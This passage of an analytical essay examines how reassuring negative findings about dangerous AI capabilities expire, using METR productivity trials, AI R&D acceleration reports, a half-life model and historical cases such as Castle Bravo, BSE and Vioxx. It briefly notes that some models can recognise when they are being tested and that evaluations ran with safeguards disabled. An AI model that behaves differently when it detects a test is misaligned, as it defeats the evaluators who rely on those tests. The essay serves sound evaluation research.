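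The positive result also has limits. The institute switched off the models' safeguards and had no security team defending the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the test therefore doesn't show that a user of the public version could break into a real company. Even so, Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the result by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now.

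The institute's series of networks resembles what Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, recommend on theoretical grounds. They place dangers on a single scale of severity and assume that a test can miss a danger but never invent one. If the tests detect danger at a constant rate r per unit of the scale, and a model has risen d units above a threshold, the chance that no test has yet shown the crossing is:

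chance of missing it = e^(−r × d)

With r at 0.2, the chance of missing the crossing is 37% when the model is 5 units past the threshold and 14% when it is 10 units past. If nobody has built tests for that part of the scale, r is zero, and the chance stays at 100% until the model reaches a level that someone does test. Bova and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to divide their effort between tests just above what current models can do, which track progress, and tests of much more severe dangers, which limit how long a crossing can go unnoticed.

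### Programming: a slowdown that probably reversed

In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, randomly allowing or forbidding AI tools on each of 246 tasks in projects they knew well. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% interval 2% to 39%), although the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

This result was stronger than a failure to find a benefit, and people commonly cited it as evidence that AI was overrated. But it covered only experts using tools from February to June 2025 on software they already knew. It did not measure how the tools affected novices or people working on unfamiliar projects.

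In August 2025, METR (2026) began a follow-up with 57 developers, ten of them from the original trial, and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks now took the returning developers 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new recruits 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so on a strict reading this is another negative finding.

METR considers the new data unreliable. More developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks for the same reason, and one finished none of the tasks where METR forbade AI. The people and tasks that AI helps most were therefore the most likely to be missing, so the true speed-up was probably larger than the measured one. METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse.

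If the two estimates for experienced developers were independent, the change from 19% slower to 18% faster would be statistically significant, with a P-value of about 0.02. This is only a rough check, since the same people contributed to both estimates and the ten who returned may not be typical of the original 16. Still, the 2025 result was most likely correct at the time and became outdated as the tools improved. METR reached a similar view from talking to the participants.

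Other evidence points in the same direction but differs on the size of the change. Respondents to METR's (2026) survey on AI use estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025, which they judged from memory, and by 2 in March 2026. METR doubts that the true effects are so large, and its own earlier trial showed that developers can report a speed-up while working more slowly.

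METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published in November 2026, describes a pilot of a new design. Participants spent up to eight hours making a program for training models run faster, using one of two randomly assigned Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Everyone had AI, so nobody had a reason to refuse, but the pilot also can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI. It therefore neither confirms nor overturns the 2025 trial.

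A much larger study from the same month found no clear benefit from better models. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) used a natural experiment in June 2026, when an American export order cut off access to Fable 5 for 19 days and most of its users switched to a model that scored about 11 points lower on a standard coding benchmark. Hua compared 297 of these users with 8,908 other developers. When the users had Fable 5, the share of their proposed code changes that went into a project within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher (−1.4 to 4.3). Across five other model upgrades, the share changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to 0.2).

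This apparently recurring null result may reflect a measure that had little room to rise. In the week before an upgrade, developers were already getting 94.5% of their changes accepted, and in a sample of about 2,000 changes, developers had accepted their own work in 95% of cases. The number of accepted changes per week is a better measure because it has no such ceiling. It rose by 2.4% after an upgrade (−4.9% to 10.2%), which makes a gain of much more than 10% unlikely in the first week. The pilot's participants worked on a single problem with a measurable score, where a better model may help more than it does with routine changes.

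### AI research: two statements from one company

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code (covered by Decrypt in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*). Its internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. According to *The News International*, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab, said in an interview published on November 29 that a major factor in the lab's recent gains was recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors.

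Both statements can be true. Suppose the index rises steadily by 10 points a quarter, but the easy improvements are running out, so people working without AI would now add only 6. AI makes a major contribution by adding the other 4, yet the index does not accelerate. Kavukcuoglu was also explaining why new models were coming out faster, and a company can release models more often without improving them faster overall.

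Something may also have changed between October and late November, but an executive's interview remark, made without a method or a figure, is weak evidence of that. The October report most likely addressed a different question from the one Kavukcuoglu did, and nothing yet shows that it was wrong.

The findings at Anthropic were different. A METR team spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and that METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. Those figures imply that the pace without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the earlier one.

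The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other labs are included. At the low end, Anthropic's acceleration would be hard to distinguish from the steady progress that DeepMind reported. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't settle the question.

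### Findings that have held

One negative finding from the same line of research still stands. In observations dated September 23, 2026, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development, though METR was uncertain. It published these observations 47 days later, on November 9. By then it had already released its longer assessment of Anthropic, and it referred readers to that assessment for a fuller picture.

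The conclusion has outlasted some of the tests behind it. In November 2025 the researcher Hjalmar Wijk noted that Anthropic's tests of AI research ability were all close to saturation, meaning that models were nearing the top score. The company had "very little evidence ruling out imminent dramatic AI R&D acceleration", in Wijk's view, as quoted by LessWrong user wunan. A year later METR found some acceleration but still thought full automation unlikely. When models saturate a test, developers lose a reason to believe that the dangerous ability is absent, but they don't yet have proof that it has arrived.

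Models also still fall short in work that requires judgement. METR asked several to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) of the research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Both findings date from November 2026, so the fact that they still hold is weak evidence that they will last. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that such capabilities are getting harder to measure, so a reversal could be hard to spot.

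Other findings stand only because nobody has retested them. For example, no one has repeated the Active Site trial with current models. A finding that has survived several attempts to overturn it deserves more trust than one that nobody has retested.

Readers hear about reversals more often than about findings that hold. A model that breaks into a network for the first time makes the news, but when a model fails at something its predecessor also failed at, its system card may not mention it. Suppose newer models overturn 30 out of 100 negative findings within a year, and researchers publicise 90% of these reversals but only 20% of the repeat failures. Readers would then hear of 27 reversals and 14 confirmations, and might conclude that two-thirds of negative findings are overturned within a year.

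### A simple model of expiry

Suppose that half of all correct negative findings stop being true of the best available systems within 12 months, and that the risk of expiry is the same every month. This rate is purely illustrative. The share still standing after t months is then:

share standing = 0.5^(t ÷ 12)

If findings have a half-life of one year, meaning that half of them expire in that time, then 0.5^0.5, or 71%, would still hold six months after data collection. If a paper appears at that point, the other 29% of such findings would be out of date on the day of publication. The table shows how much these percentages depend on the assumed half-life.

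| Half-life | Still standing after 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 50% | 25% | 6% |
| 12 months | 71% | 50% | 25% |
| 24 months | 84% | 71% | 50% |

In this model, a negative result loses value with age even if the test was good. In the earlier worked example, a negative result from a test with 80% sensitivity lowered the probability of a dangerous capability from 20% to 5%, while one from a test with 30% sensitivity lowered it only to 16%. With a 12-month half-life, the probability that the best available system has the capability six months later is 5% plus 29% of the remaining 95%, or about 33%. For the weaker test it is about 40%. The gap between the two tests shrinks from 11 percentage points to 7 after six months and to about 3 after two years. An evaluator with a fixed budget may therefore do better to run a decent test every few months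 than an excellent one every two years.

Each of the three ways a finding can go out of date adds to the monthly risk that it will. Suppose that better models alone would give findings a half-life of 24 months, better elicitation alone 36 months, and new tools alone 72 months. Together they give a half-life of 12 months, because 1/24 + 1/36 + 1/72 = 1/12. If a finding is only that one named model lacks the ability, a better model can't overturn it, and the half-life rises to 24 months. This narrower finding is no more useful to readers who want to know about the newest systems.

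A constant monthly risk is a crude assumption because findings tend to expire when a developer releases a new model, and a near miss usually expires sooner than a bad failure. Evaluators who know how far a model fell short can instead estimate how long progress will take to close the gap. According to Newsroom America, METR's original data showed the length of the tasks that leading models can complete doubling every four months. If a threat requires 16 hours of skilled work and the best model can manage two hours, the three doublings needed would take a year at that rate. That estimate applies only to work resembling METR's tasks, and progress has been weaker where success is hard to check.

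To estimate a real half-life for negative findings, researchers would need a register that records each test's date, model, elicitation and tools, and how far the model fell short. They would then have to repeat every test on a fixed schedule with the best current system, including tests nobody expects to come out differently, because retesting only the findings they already doubted would make the half-life look too short.

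The half-life is easy to calculate. Suppose researchers follow 40 findings for an average of 10 months each, and 23 of them fail. That is 23 failures in 400 months of observation, or 5.75% a month, which gives a half-life of about 12 months. A finding that still holds when the study ends adds its months to the total but doesn't count as a failure. A test can show only that a finding failed at some point since the previous test, so researchers have to test often enough to date the failures reasonably well.

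Existing papers are a poor substitute for such a register. More than four-fifths of the papers that Gringras and Salahshoor could read in full omit the test date, so readers cannot tell how old the findings were when they were published.

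## How often have reassuring findings in other fields been overturned?

Nobody keeps a register of negative findings about AI, but medicine has something close to one in its drug approvals. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug, it publicly judges that the benefits outweigh the known risks. Years later, researchers can count how many of those drugs turned out to have problems.

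### Drugs that passed their trials

*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. Of these, 32% had at least one "safety event", meaning that the drug left the market for safety reasons, or that the FDA gave it a new boxed warning (the most serious kind on a label) or issued a safety communication about it.

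Only three of these events were withdrawals; the rest were 61 boxed warnings and 59 safety communications (HealthDay, 2017). If "overturned" means that the drug should not have been on sale at all, the rate is closer to 1.4% than 32%.

For cancer drugs, the rate depends heavily on what counts as overturning a finding. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* reports later safety actions for 36 of 52 drugs (69%), but that count includes ordinary additions to a label's list of precautions. Boxed warnings, safety communications and withdrawals affected at most 12 of the 52 (23%). An older estimate, quoted in *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, gives a new drug a 20% chance of a boxed warning or withdrawal within 25 years. A reasonable starting estimate for the rate of serious corrections is therefore between a fifth and a third over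 ten years or more.

Approval trials miss these problems because they are too small and too short. According to The Hospitalist, most enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. By the rule of three, if 1,000 people take a drug and none has a particular reaction, the reaction could still affect 0.3% of users, or 3,000 in every million. A larger trial would fix that, but a six-month trial of any size will miss a harm that takes two years to appear.

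Downing and colleagues also found more safety events among drugs that the FDA approved close to its decision deadline. Drugs it reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many safety events as the rest. The quick approvals may have been the easy cases, so this doesn't show that deadlines cause mistakes.

### Treatments that turned out not to work

A second count is more about whether treatments work than whether they are safe. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) looked for "medical reversals", in which a trial finds that an established practice is no better than doing less or than what doctors did before. It found 396 among 3,017 randomized trials, or 13%. But 1,373 of those trials tested new treatments, so they could not find a reversal. Among the 1,644 trials of existing practice, the share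 is 24%.

National guidelines, for example, recommended tight stockings to prevent blood clots after a stroke. In a trial of about 2,500 patients, 10% of those who wore the stockings developed clots, compared with 10.5% of those who did not, and the wearers had more side effects.

The 24% is not the share of all medical practice that is useless, because researchers are more likely to test practices they already doubt. Some of the reversals are also doubtful. Herrera-Perez and colleagues include a trial of breast screening for women in their forties, in which the women offered screening had 17% fewer deaths from breast cancer, with a 95% interval from 34% fewer to 4% more. Counting that result as a reversal treats a failure to show that screening worked as proof that it was useless, a confusion that Altman and Bland complained about in 1995. The trial's final results, published in 2020, showed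 a statistically significant reduction in these deaths of about a quarter in the first ten years.

Systematic reviews, which combine all the trials on a question, confirmed 209 of the 396 reversals. Counting only those reversals lowers the share of trials that overturned an existing practice to about 13%. A negative finding can therefore overturn a belief or later be overturned itself, and it needs the same scrutiny in either case.

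These counts give a rough frequency but say little about why a reassuring finding fails. For that, individual cases are more useful.

### Castle Bravo: fallout that nobody had measured

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Planners expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but the actual yield was 15, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). Fallout reached inhabited atolls more than 100 miles away. The Americans evacuated 236 islanders, some of them seriously ill, and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat also suffered radiation sickness.

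Ord and colleagues, like most writers on the test, blame the designers' neglect of lithium-7, the more common form of lithium. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, say this explanation is false. Modern calculations at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, show that lithium-7 contributed little to the yield, and a second weapons laboratory got similar results with its own programs. The explanation was plausible because scientists did revise one key measurement of lithium-7 more than sixfold in the months after the test. Bates and Chadwick suspect an error elsewhere in the designers' calculations and think the real cause may never be fully understood.

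The reassuring finding that failed was about where the fallout would go, and the size of the explosion was probably not what put the islanders in danger. *Castle Bravo*, a government history (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), reports that the designers had warned of a possible 15 megatons 11 days beforehand, and that the organisers based protective measures on the largest possible yield. A 7-megaton test later in the series produced a cloud not much smaller than Bravo's.

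In November 1952 the United States exploded a 10.4-megaton device, Ivy Mike. Monitors found only traces of fallout beyond the immediate area and could account for only about 5% of the debris. Many of those involved concluded that the rest had stayed in the stratosphere, where it would spread out and lose most of its radioactivity before coming down. But much of the surrounding area was open ocean, where nobody was measuring. Scientists who met in December 1953 recognised that no measurement would have detected debris that fell there. Finding no fallout was about equally probable whether the debris had fallen into the sea or stayed in the stratosphere, so the likelihood ratio was close to 1 and the result was almost no evidence for either explanation.

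The organisers were cautious about the theory. They refused a proposal from the task force's weather officer to relax the rule that high-level winds must blow away from inhabited islands. They also added safety margins to their forecast, for example by assuming dangerous fallout would last 12 hours instead of 6. But they modelled the source of the fallout as a column 15 miles wide that stopped at the base of the stratosphere. They assumed anything higher would take more than 12 hours to come down. In fact, the top of the cloud spread to about 100 miles across and contained large particles that fell quickly. Fallout began to reach the northern islands of Rongelap Atoll within five hours.

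In one respect, precautions had weakened. Meade records in *The Forgotten Marshallese of Wotho, Rongelap and Utirik Atolls* that the Americans temporarily moved the people of Rongelap before the first tests at Bikini in 1946, which involved far smaller bombs. In 1954 they left the islanders at home and planned to evacuate them only if radiation readings required it. When a monitoring station reported high radiation on the afternoon of the test, the command at first discounted the message because the observer was untrained and an aircraft had reported no contamination nearby. The evacuations began the next day.

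Kunkle and Ristvet worked for institutions with a stake in how people remember the test, and they defend the organisers on many points. But they reject the government's original excuse, a sudden change in the wind, which makes their account of the cause more credible.

### BSE: an analogy with sheep

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or "mad cow disease", is a fatal brain disease that British vets identified in 1986. In 1988 the government asked a small group of scientists under Sir Richard Southwood, an Oxford zoologist, whether BSE threatened people. In February 1989 ministers told the UK Parliament that the group had concluded the risk of transmission to humans appeared remote.

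The group could not test this directly, because nobody could deliberately expose people to the disease, and if it did spread to them, symptoms might take years or decades to appear. It reasoned instead from scrapie, a similar disease that sheep had carried for more than 200 years without any known harm to the people who ate them. If BSE was scrapie in a new host, it was probably harmless to people too. In its report, the group acknowledged the weakness of this reasoning and warned that if it was wrong, "the implications would be extremely serious".

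Officials and ministers often left out the warning when they repeated the conclusion. In May 1990 a pet cat died of a similar disease, which scrapie had never been known to cause in cats. This was evidence that BSE could infect animals that scrapie did not, so the analogy with scrapie was unsafe. That month the agriculture minister tried to reassure the public by offering his young daughter a beefburger in front of the cameras.

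In March 1996 the government announced that ten people had developed a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal human brain disease, and that BSE was the most likely cause. The cases were detected quickly because the Southwood group had recommended monitoring for such cases, and a national surveillance unit had been operating since 1990. The new form has killed 178 people in Britain.

Unlike the organisers of Bravo, the British government tightened some precautions after receiving reassuring advice. It had already banned the cattle feed that was spreading the disease, and in November 1989 it went beyond the group's advice by banning brain, spinal cord and other high-risk tissue from human food. These rules probably saved many lives, but people who believed there was no danger did not apply them carefully. Contaminated feed still reached cattle, and more than 40,000 animals born after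 the feed ban developed BSE. In 1995 inspectors still found pieces of spinal cord attached to carcasses that slaughterhouses had passed as fit to eat. In 2000 Lord Phillips's public inquiry accepted that ministers had believed what they said, but called the campaign of reassurance a mistake.

The BSE case therefore involved a scientific error and an error in how the finding was used. The group's estimate was wrong, though honestly qualified. Treating this provisional opinion as a settled result then weakened safeguards that were still formally in force.

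### Rofecoxib: short trials and long use

Rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, was a painkiller meant to be easier on the stomach than older drugs. The FDA approved it in 1999 after trials with roughly 5,000 patients showed no clear danger to the heart. Most of those trials were short.

The first warning came in 2000 from VIGOR, a Merck trial that compared rofecoxib with an older painkiller, naproxen, in 8,076 people with arthritis. Rofecoxib caused fewer stomach problems, but 0.4% of the people taking it had heart attacks, against 0.1% of those taking naproxen. The published paper left out three heart attacks in the rofecoxib group. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether rofecoxib was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them. Merck favoured the second explanation, but for naproxen to account for the whole difference, it would have had to prevent about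 three-quarters of heart attacks, far more than aspirin does.

In 2001 Merck scientists and outside colleagues published a reassuring analysis of 23 trials with more than 28,000 patients. Patients taking rofecoxib had 0.84 times the rate of heart attacks, strokes and similar events of those taking a placebo (95% interval 0.51 to 1.38). But the trials followed patients for an average of only about six months, or about 14,000 patient-years in total, so the evidence was weaker than the number of patients made it look.

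Merck found rofecoxib's cardiovascular risk in a trial meant to test whether the drug prevented growths in the bowel. The trial gave 2,586 people either rofecoxib or a placebo for up to three years. By September 2004, 46 people on rofecoxib had suffered a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 on the placebo. Adjusted for time spent in the trial, the rate was 1.92 times as high on rofecoxib. Merck withdrew the drug that month. David Graham of the FDA and colleagues later estimated that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

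The ratio of 1.92 is well outside the interval from the earlier analysis. That analysis mostly covered a few months of treatment, but many patients took the drug for much longer.

Precautions lagged behind the evidence throughout. The label did not include the VIGOR heart results until April 2002, two years after Merck first saw them, and doctors wrote tens of millions of prescriptions in the meantime. In late 2004 a Swiss group combined the trials in the order they had finished and concluded that the added risk of heart attack had been visible by the end of 2000. Merck disputed the method, but to justify a warning in 2000, Merck and the FDA needed only to give the unwelcome explanation of VIGOR as much weight as the convenient one, not to prove it.

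### The atmosphere did not catch fire

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the heat of an atomic bomb could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough energy to fuse more nuclei and spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe, another physicist on the project, soon calculated that this was extremely unlikely. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in a Los Alamos report dated 1946, a year after the first explosion.

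They compared the energy that burning air would gain from fusion with the energy it would lose as radiation. If the losses are greater at every temperature, the reaction dies out. They didn't know exactly how readily nitrogen nuclei react, so they assumed a rate much higher than they thought realistic. Even then, the losses were always at least about 1.6 times the gains. The ratio was that low only at temperatures that no bomb then planned could reach over a large enough volume of air. They also identified a further effect that would increase the losses.

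The calculation has held through every nuclear test since, including a Soviet bomb of 50 megatons. Nobody would have been left to record a failure, so this record is weaker evidence that such calculations are reliable than it looks, unless Thomas's reply to that kind of argument is correct. The better reason to trust the calculation is that the physicists assumed values that made disaster more likely for most of what they didn't know. They were also candid about its limits, and recommended further work because the argument was complex and the experimental basis thin.

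### Recombinant DNA: how a negative finding loosened the rules

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. Some feared that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and spread cancer. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued rules that banned some experiments and confined others to special laboratories.

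Malcolm Martin and Wallace Rowe of the NIH then led a direct test of this fear. They chose a virus that infects mice very easily and can give them tumours, put its DNA into a weakened laboratory strain of the bacterium, and exposed mice to the result. If bacteria could pass on any virus this way, they should pass on this one, and the researchers had a sensitive test for infection. The virus by itself, the positive control, infected mice readily, but live bacteria carrying its DNA did not. Some other combinations infected mice when injected, but far less readily than the virus.

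Critics replied that those few infections showed a new route for a virus to spread, and that the experiments did not cover other dangers, such as bacteria that produce a hormone inside the gut. The first objection is weak because the relevant comparison was with the natural virus, which was much more dangerous than the bacteria tested. The second is correct, so the NIH was wise not to rely on those experiments alone.

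Infectious disease specialists who met in 1977 had also concluded that the laboratory strain lacked several traits it would need to cause an epidemic. When volunteers swallowed the strain, it soon disappeared from their bodies. Biologists had discovered that animal genes often contain interruptions that bacteria cannot process, which made a bacterium less likely to produce a working animal protein by accident. These arguments could all be wrong, but for different reasons.

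The NIH relaxed its rules gradually. Revised guidelines took effect in January 1979, shortly before the mouse results appeared in print. A revision a year later moved most work with the weakened strain to the lowest level of containment, and more changes followed in the early 1980s. Stricter rules stayed in place for dangerous microbes, which the experiments had not tested, and local safety committees continued to oversee the work. If trouble had appeared after the first step, the NIH could have stopped there. In more than four decades, nobody has traced an epidemic to this kind of research.

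The finding was a good reason to move effort because it came from testing the kind of case people feared most. Martin and Rowe failed with an especially infectious virus, which gave some reassurance about many milder ones they never tested. Failure with a feeble virus would have revealed little about a dangerous one. But the mouse results alone could not justify everything that followed, because the NIH later also exempted most work with some other microbes, such as baker's yeast.

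### What separated the findings that held

| Case | Basis of the finding | Did it cover the conditions that mattered? | Investigators | Monitoring afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castle Bravo | Inference from one earlier test | No, most of the ocean went unmeasured | The organisation running the tests | Good, but the command doubted an early warning | Failed in 16 months |
| BSE | Analogy with a sheep disease | No | Outside scientists | Good from 1990 | Failed in 7 years |
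| Rofecoxib | Direct trials | Only for short-term use | Mostly the manufacturer | Slow | Failed in 5 years |
| Burning atmosphere | Calculation with pessimistic assumptions | Yes | The laboratory building the bomb | Impossible | Held |
| Recombinant DNA | Direct tests and other evidence | Yes, for the weakened strain | The agency that funded the research | Local committees | Held |

In these cases, how investigators handled what they didn't know was a better guide to whether a reassuring finding would hold than whether they had tested it directly. The reassurance about rofecoxib failed despite dozens of direct trials, while the atmospheric calculation held even though it was entirely theoretical. Konopinski and colleagues assumed that nitrogen was more reactive than they believed, and Martin and Rowe chose an unusually infectious virus. The findings that failed depended on comforting but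 unverified assumptions: that debris would stay in the stratosphere, that BSE would behave like scrapie, or that naproxen was protecting the heart.

Bravo shows that general caution is not enough. Its planners doubled the period of dangerous fallout and widened the danger zone on the map. These margins adjusted numbers within their forecast but did not account for its error about the shape and height of the cloud.

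The criterion of testing the right population or conditions applies to all five cases, although it is easier to judge in hindsight. In 2001 it was obvious that many patients would take rofecoxib for longer than six months, though not that six months was too short a time to study it. Investigators could have stated the gap between study length and expected use at the time, without knowing whether it mattered.

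Researchers' independence explains less than one might expect about which findings held. The Southwood group was wrong despite having no stake in the beef industry, and both findings that held came from people with an obvious interest in the answer. Five cases are too few to settle the question, but independence probably matters more for interpreting ambiguous results, as with VIGOR, than for choosing a sound method.

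If a reassuring finding is false, monitoring largely determines how much harm follows. British doctors spotted the new brain disease after about ten cases. Nobody had set up a comparable system to count heart attacks among people taking rofecoxib, and the extra ones were hard to notice because heart attacks are common anyway. Monitoring works best for a harm that is rare without the suspected cause.

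These five cases can't show how often reassuring findings fail, because they were chosen for being well known, and a reassurance usually becomes well known by failing badly. Even a feature that all the failures share may not predict failure. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 reassuring findings eventually fail, and that 70 of the 100 relied on inference instead of a direct test. If 630 of the 900 that held also relied on inference, the share is 70% in both groups, and relying on inference doesn't predict failure. To learn what does, researchers would need a complete list of findings from before anyone knew how they would turn out, as Downing and colleagues had for drugs. Their results on accelerated approvals and deadlines are therefore a better guide to what predicts failure than famous cases are.

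### Why the rates don't carry over to AI

Rofecoxib did not change between 1999 and 2004, so each new trial added to what doctors already knew about it. A finding about AI can be wrong from the start, as these findings were, but it can also be right and then go out of date, because AI developers replace their models every few months.

If 32% of drugs have a safety event in 11.7 years, and the risk is the same every year, half of them would have one in about 21 years. The earlier illustration for AI assumed a much faster rate, with half of all correct negative findings expiring in one year. If other AI findings were wrong from the start, and these errors came to light at the same rate as problems with drugs, they would account for less than 5% of all failures. Capability tests are probably less reliable than drug trials, but even if errors came to light ten times as fast, they would account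 for only about a third of failures. The rest would be correct findings that had expired.

Unlike findings about a virus, reassuring findings about AI also face deliberate attempts to defeat them. People who want to misuse a model will look for whatever the testers missed, and some models can recognise a test. In this respect AI resembles computer security more than medicine, so the medical rates are likely to be too optimistic for AI.

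Worst-case design carries over to AI evaluation better, though only in part. Evaluators can give a model without safeguards to skilled users with good tools and plenty of time, and if those users get no help from it, novices with the same model probably won't either. The Active Site trial tested only novices, so its result does not extend to more capable people the way the mouse experiments extended to milder viruses. Evaluators also cannot choose the most dangerous future model to test, whereas Martin and Rowe could pick an especially infectious virus because virologists already knew the range of viruses.

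In some ways AI developers are better placed than drug companies. A company that runs a model on its own servers can see within hours how people use it, and can restrict or withdraw it the same day, whereas rofecoxib stayed on the market for more than four years after the first clear warning about it. That advantage depends on someone looking for the harm and believing the first report of it.

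## How should a changed belief change the division of effort?

Someone who now thinks a threat is less likely still has to decide how much less work to do on it. That depends on how many people already work on the threat, as well as on the size of the risk. Suppose 200 people work on one threat and five work on another that is a tenth as serious. The 200 have probably taken the most useful projects in their field, so the next person may well do more good in the smaller field, where good projects remain undone.

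The best division of effort depends on marginal value, the benefit from one more unit of work. Funders have divided their effort as well as possible when the next unit would do equal good everywhere, because otherwise they could do more good by moving a unit from where it does less to where it does more. Bernard Koopman's *The Optimum Distribution of Effort* (1953) treats the general problem of dividing limited effort between two related tasks.

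### The simplest rule

To apply this condition, a funder has to know how fast returns diminish. *The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) argues that a research field's benefits often grow with the logarithm of the resources invested in it. Suppose a field contains many separate problems that take anywhere from days to decades to solve, and the hard ones are no more valuable on average than the easy ones. If there are about as many problems that take 100 days as problems that take 10, solving the harder group takes ten times as much work for about the same benefit. Each doubling of total effort then adds roughly the same benefit.

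Give each risk a weight, w, equal to its probability times the loss if it happens. If the benefit of putting effort x into a risk is proportional to w × ln(x), the next unit of effort is worth w ÷ x. For that to be equal across all risks, each x must be the same multiple of its w, so:

share of effort for a risk = its weight ÷ the total of all weights

This assumes all the risks are equally tractable. If each doubling of effort removes twice as large a fraction of one risk as of the others, that risk's weight should double.

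Suppose a funder divides effort in proportion to weights of 0.3 for biological misuse, 0.3 for hacking and 0.4 for loss of human control over AI. (The numbers are invented.) A negative finding then cuts the weight of biological misuse by a third, to 0.2, about as far as the median forecaster moved after the Active Site trial. The weights now add up to 0.9, so the shares of effort change from 30%, 30% and 40% to about 22%, 33% and 44%. Biological misuse loses about a quarter of its effort.

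Before any researchers switch areas, the next unit of effort is worth 0.2 ÷ 30 in biology and 0.3 ÷ 30 in hacking, so it does 1.5 times as much good in hacking. One researcher's effort is too small to change these values, so the shares describe how the whole field should divide its effort rather than how each person should divide a working week.

The weight should use the probability that will apply when the work produces results. In the earlier example, a negative result lowered the probability that a model was capable from 20% to 5%, so the weight for a safeguard on that model falls by three-quarters. Suppose instead that a research project will take two years and, as in the earlier illustration, half of all true negative findings expire each year. The probability that the best system available in two years has the capability is then about 76% after the negative result, compared with 80%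 without it. The finding therefore justifies a large cut in safeguards for today's model but hardly affects the case for the two-year project.

### Steeper and flatter returns

The table shows how biology's share changes, with the same weights, if returns diminish faster or more slowly than under the logarithmic rule.

| When effort doubles, the next unit is worth | Effort is proportional to | Biology's share before | Biology's share after |
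|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter as much | The square root of the weight | 32% | 27% |
| Half as much (logarithmic) | The weight | 30% | 22% |
| 71% as much | The square of the weight | 26% | 14% |
| Just as much | Nothing; the largest weight gets everything | 0% | 0% |

The more slowly the returns to extra spending diminish, the more a funder should concentrate on the largest risks and the more a change of belief should shift the budget.

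Cotton-Barratt gives some idea of which row is realistic. In one model, a field has 100 problems, each 5% harder than the last, and researchers work on all of them in parallel because they can't tell which are easy. As total effort rises from 1,000 to 2,000 units, the value of the next unit falls by a factor of about 1.4, which matches the third row. With 200 problems covering a wider range of difficulty, it falls by a factor of 1.9, close to the logarithmic case. Returns are flatter in the smaller field because researchers run out of problems and concentrate on those that remain. Cotton-Barratt doubts that this happens often, since more work in a field usually raises new questions, but expects the logarithmic rule to fail near the beginning and end of a field's life. The rule fails at zero effort because it makes the first unit infinitely valuable, and its advice never to abandon a risk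 completely comes partly from that assumption.

A different approach is to maximise the chance of surviving every risk. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) treats this as the product of the chances of surviving each risk, and assumes that each unit of money spent on a risk adds a fixed amount to the chance of surviving it. The best split then depends on the ratio of each risk's survival probability to its "addressability", which is how much each unit of money raises that probability.

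Suppose three independent risks of catastrophe stand at 30%, 30% and 40%, returns are constant, and spending the whole budget on any one risk would raise the chance of surviving it by 15 points. The best plan makes the three chances of survival equal by giving 78% of the money to the largest risk and 11% to each of the others. If a negative finding cuts one of the 30% risks to 20%, that risk gets nothing, and the other two get 17% and 83%. The same change of belief removes a quarter of biology's effort under logarithmic returns, but all of it here. Elga and colleagues acknowledge that constant returns are unrealistic in most real cases.

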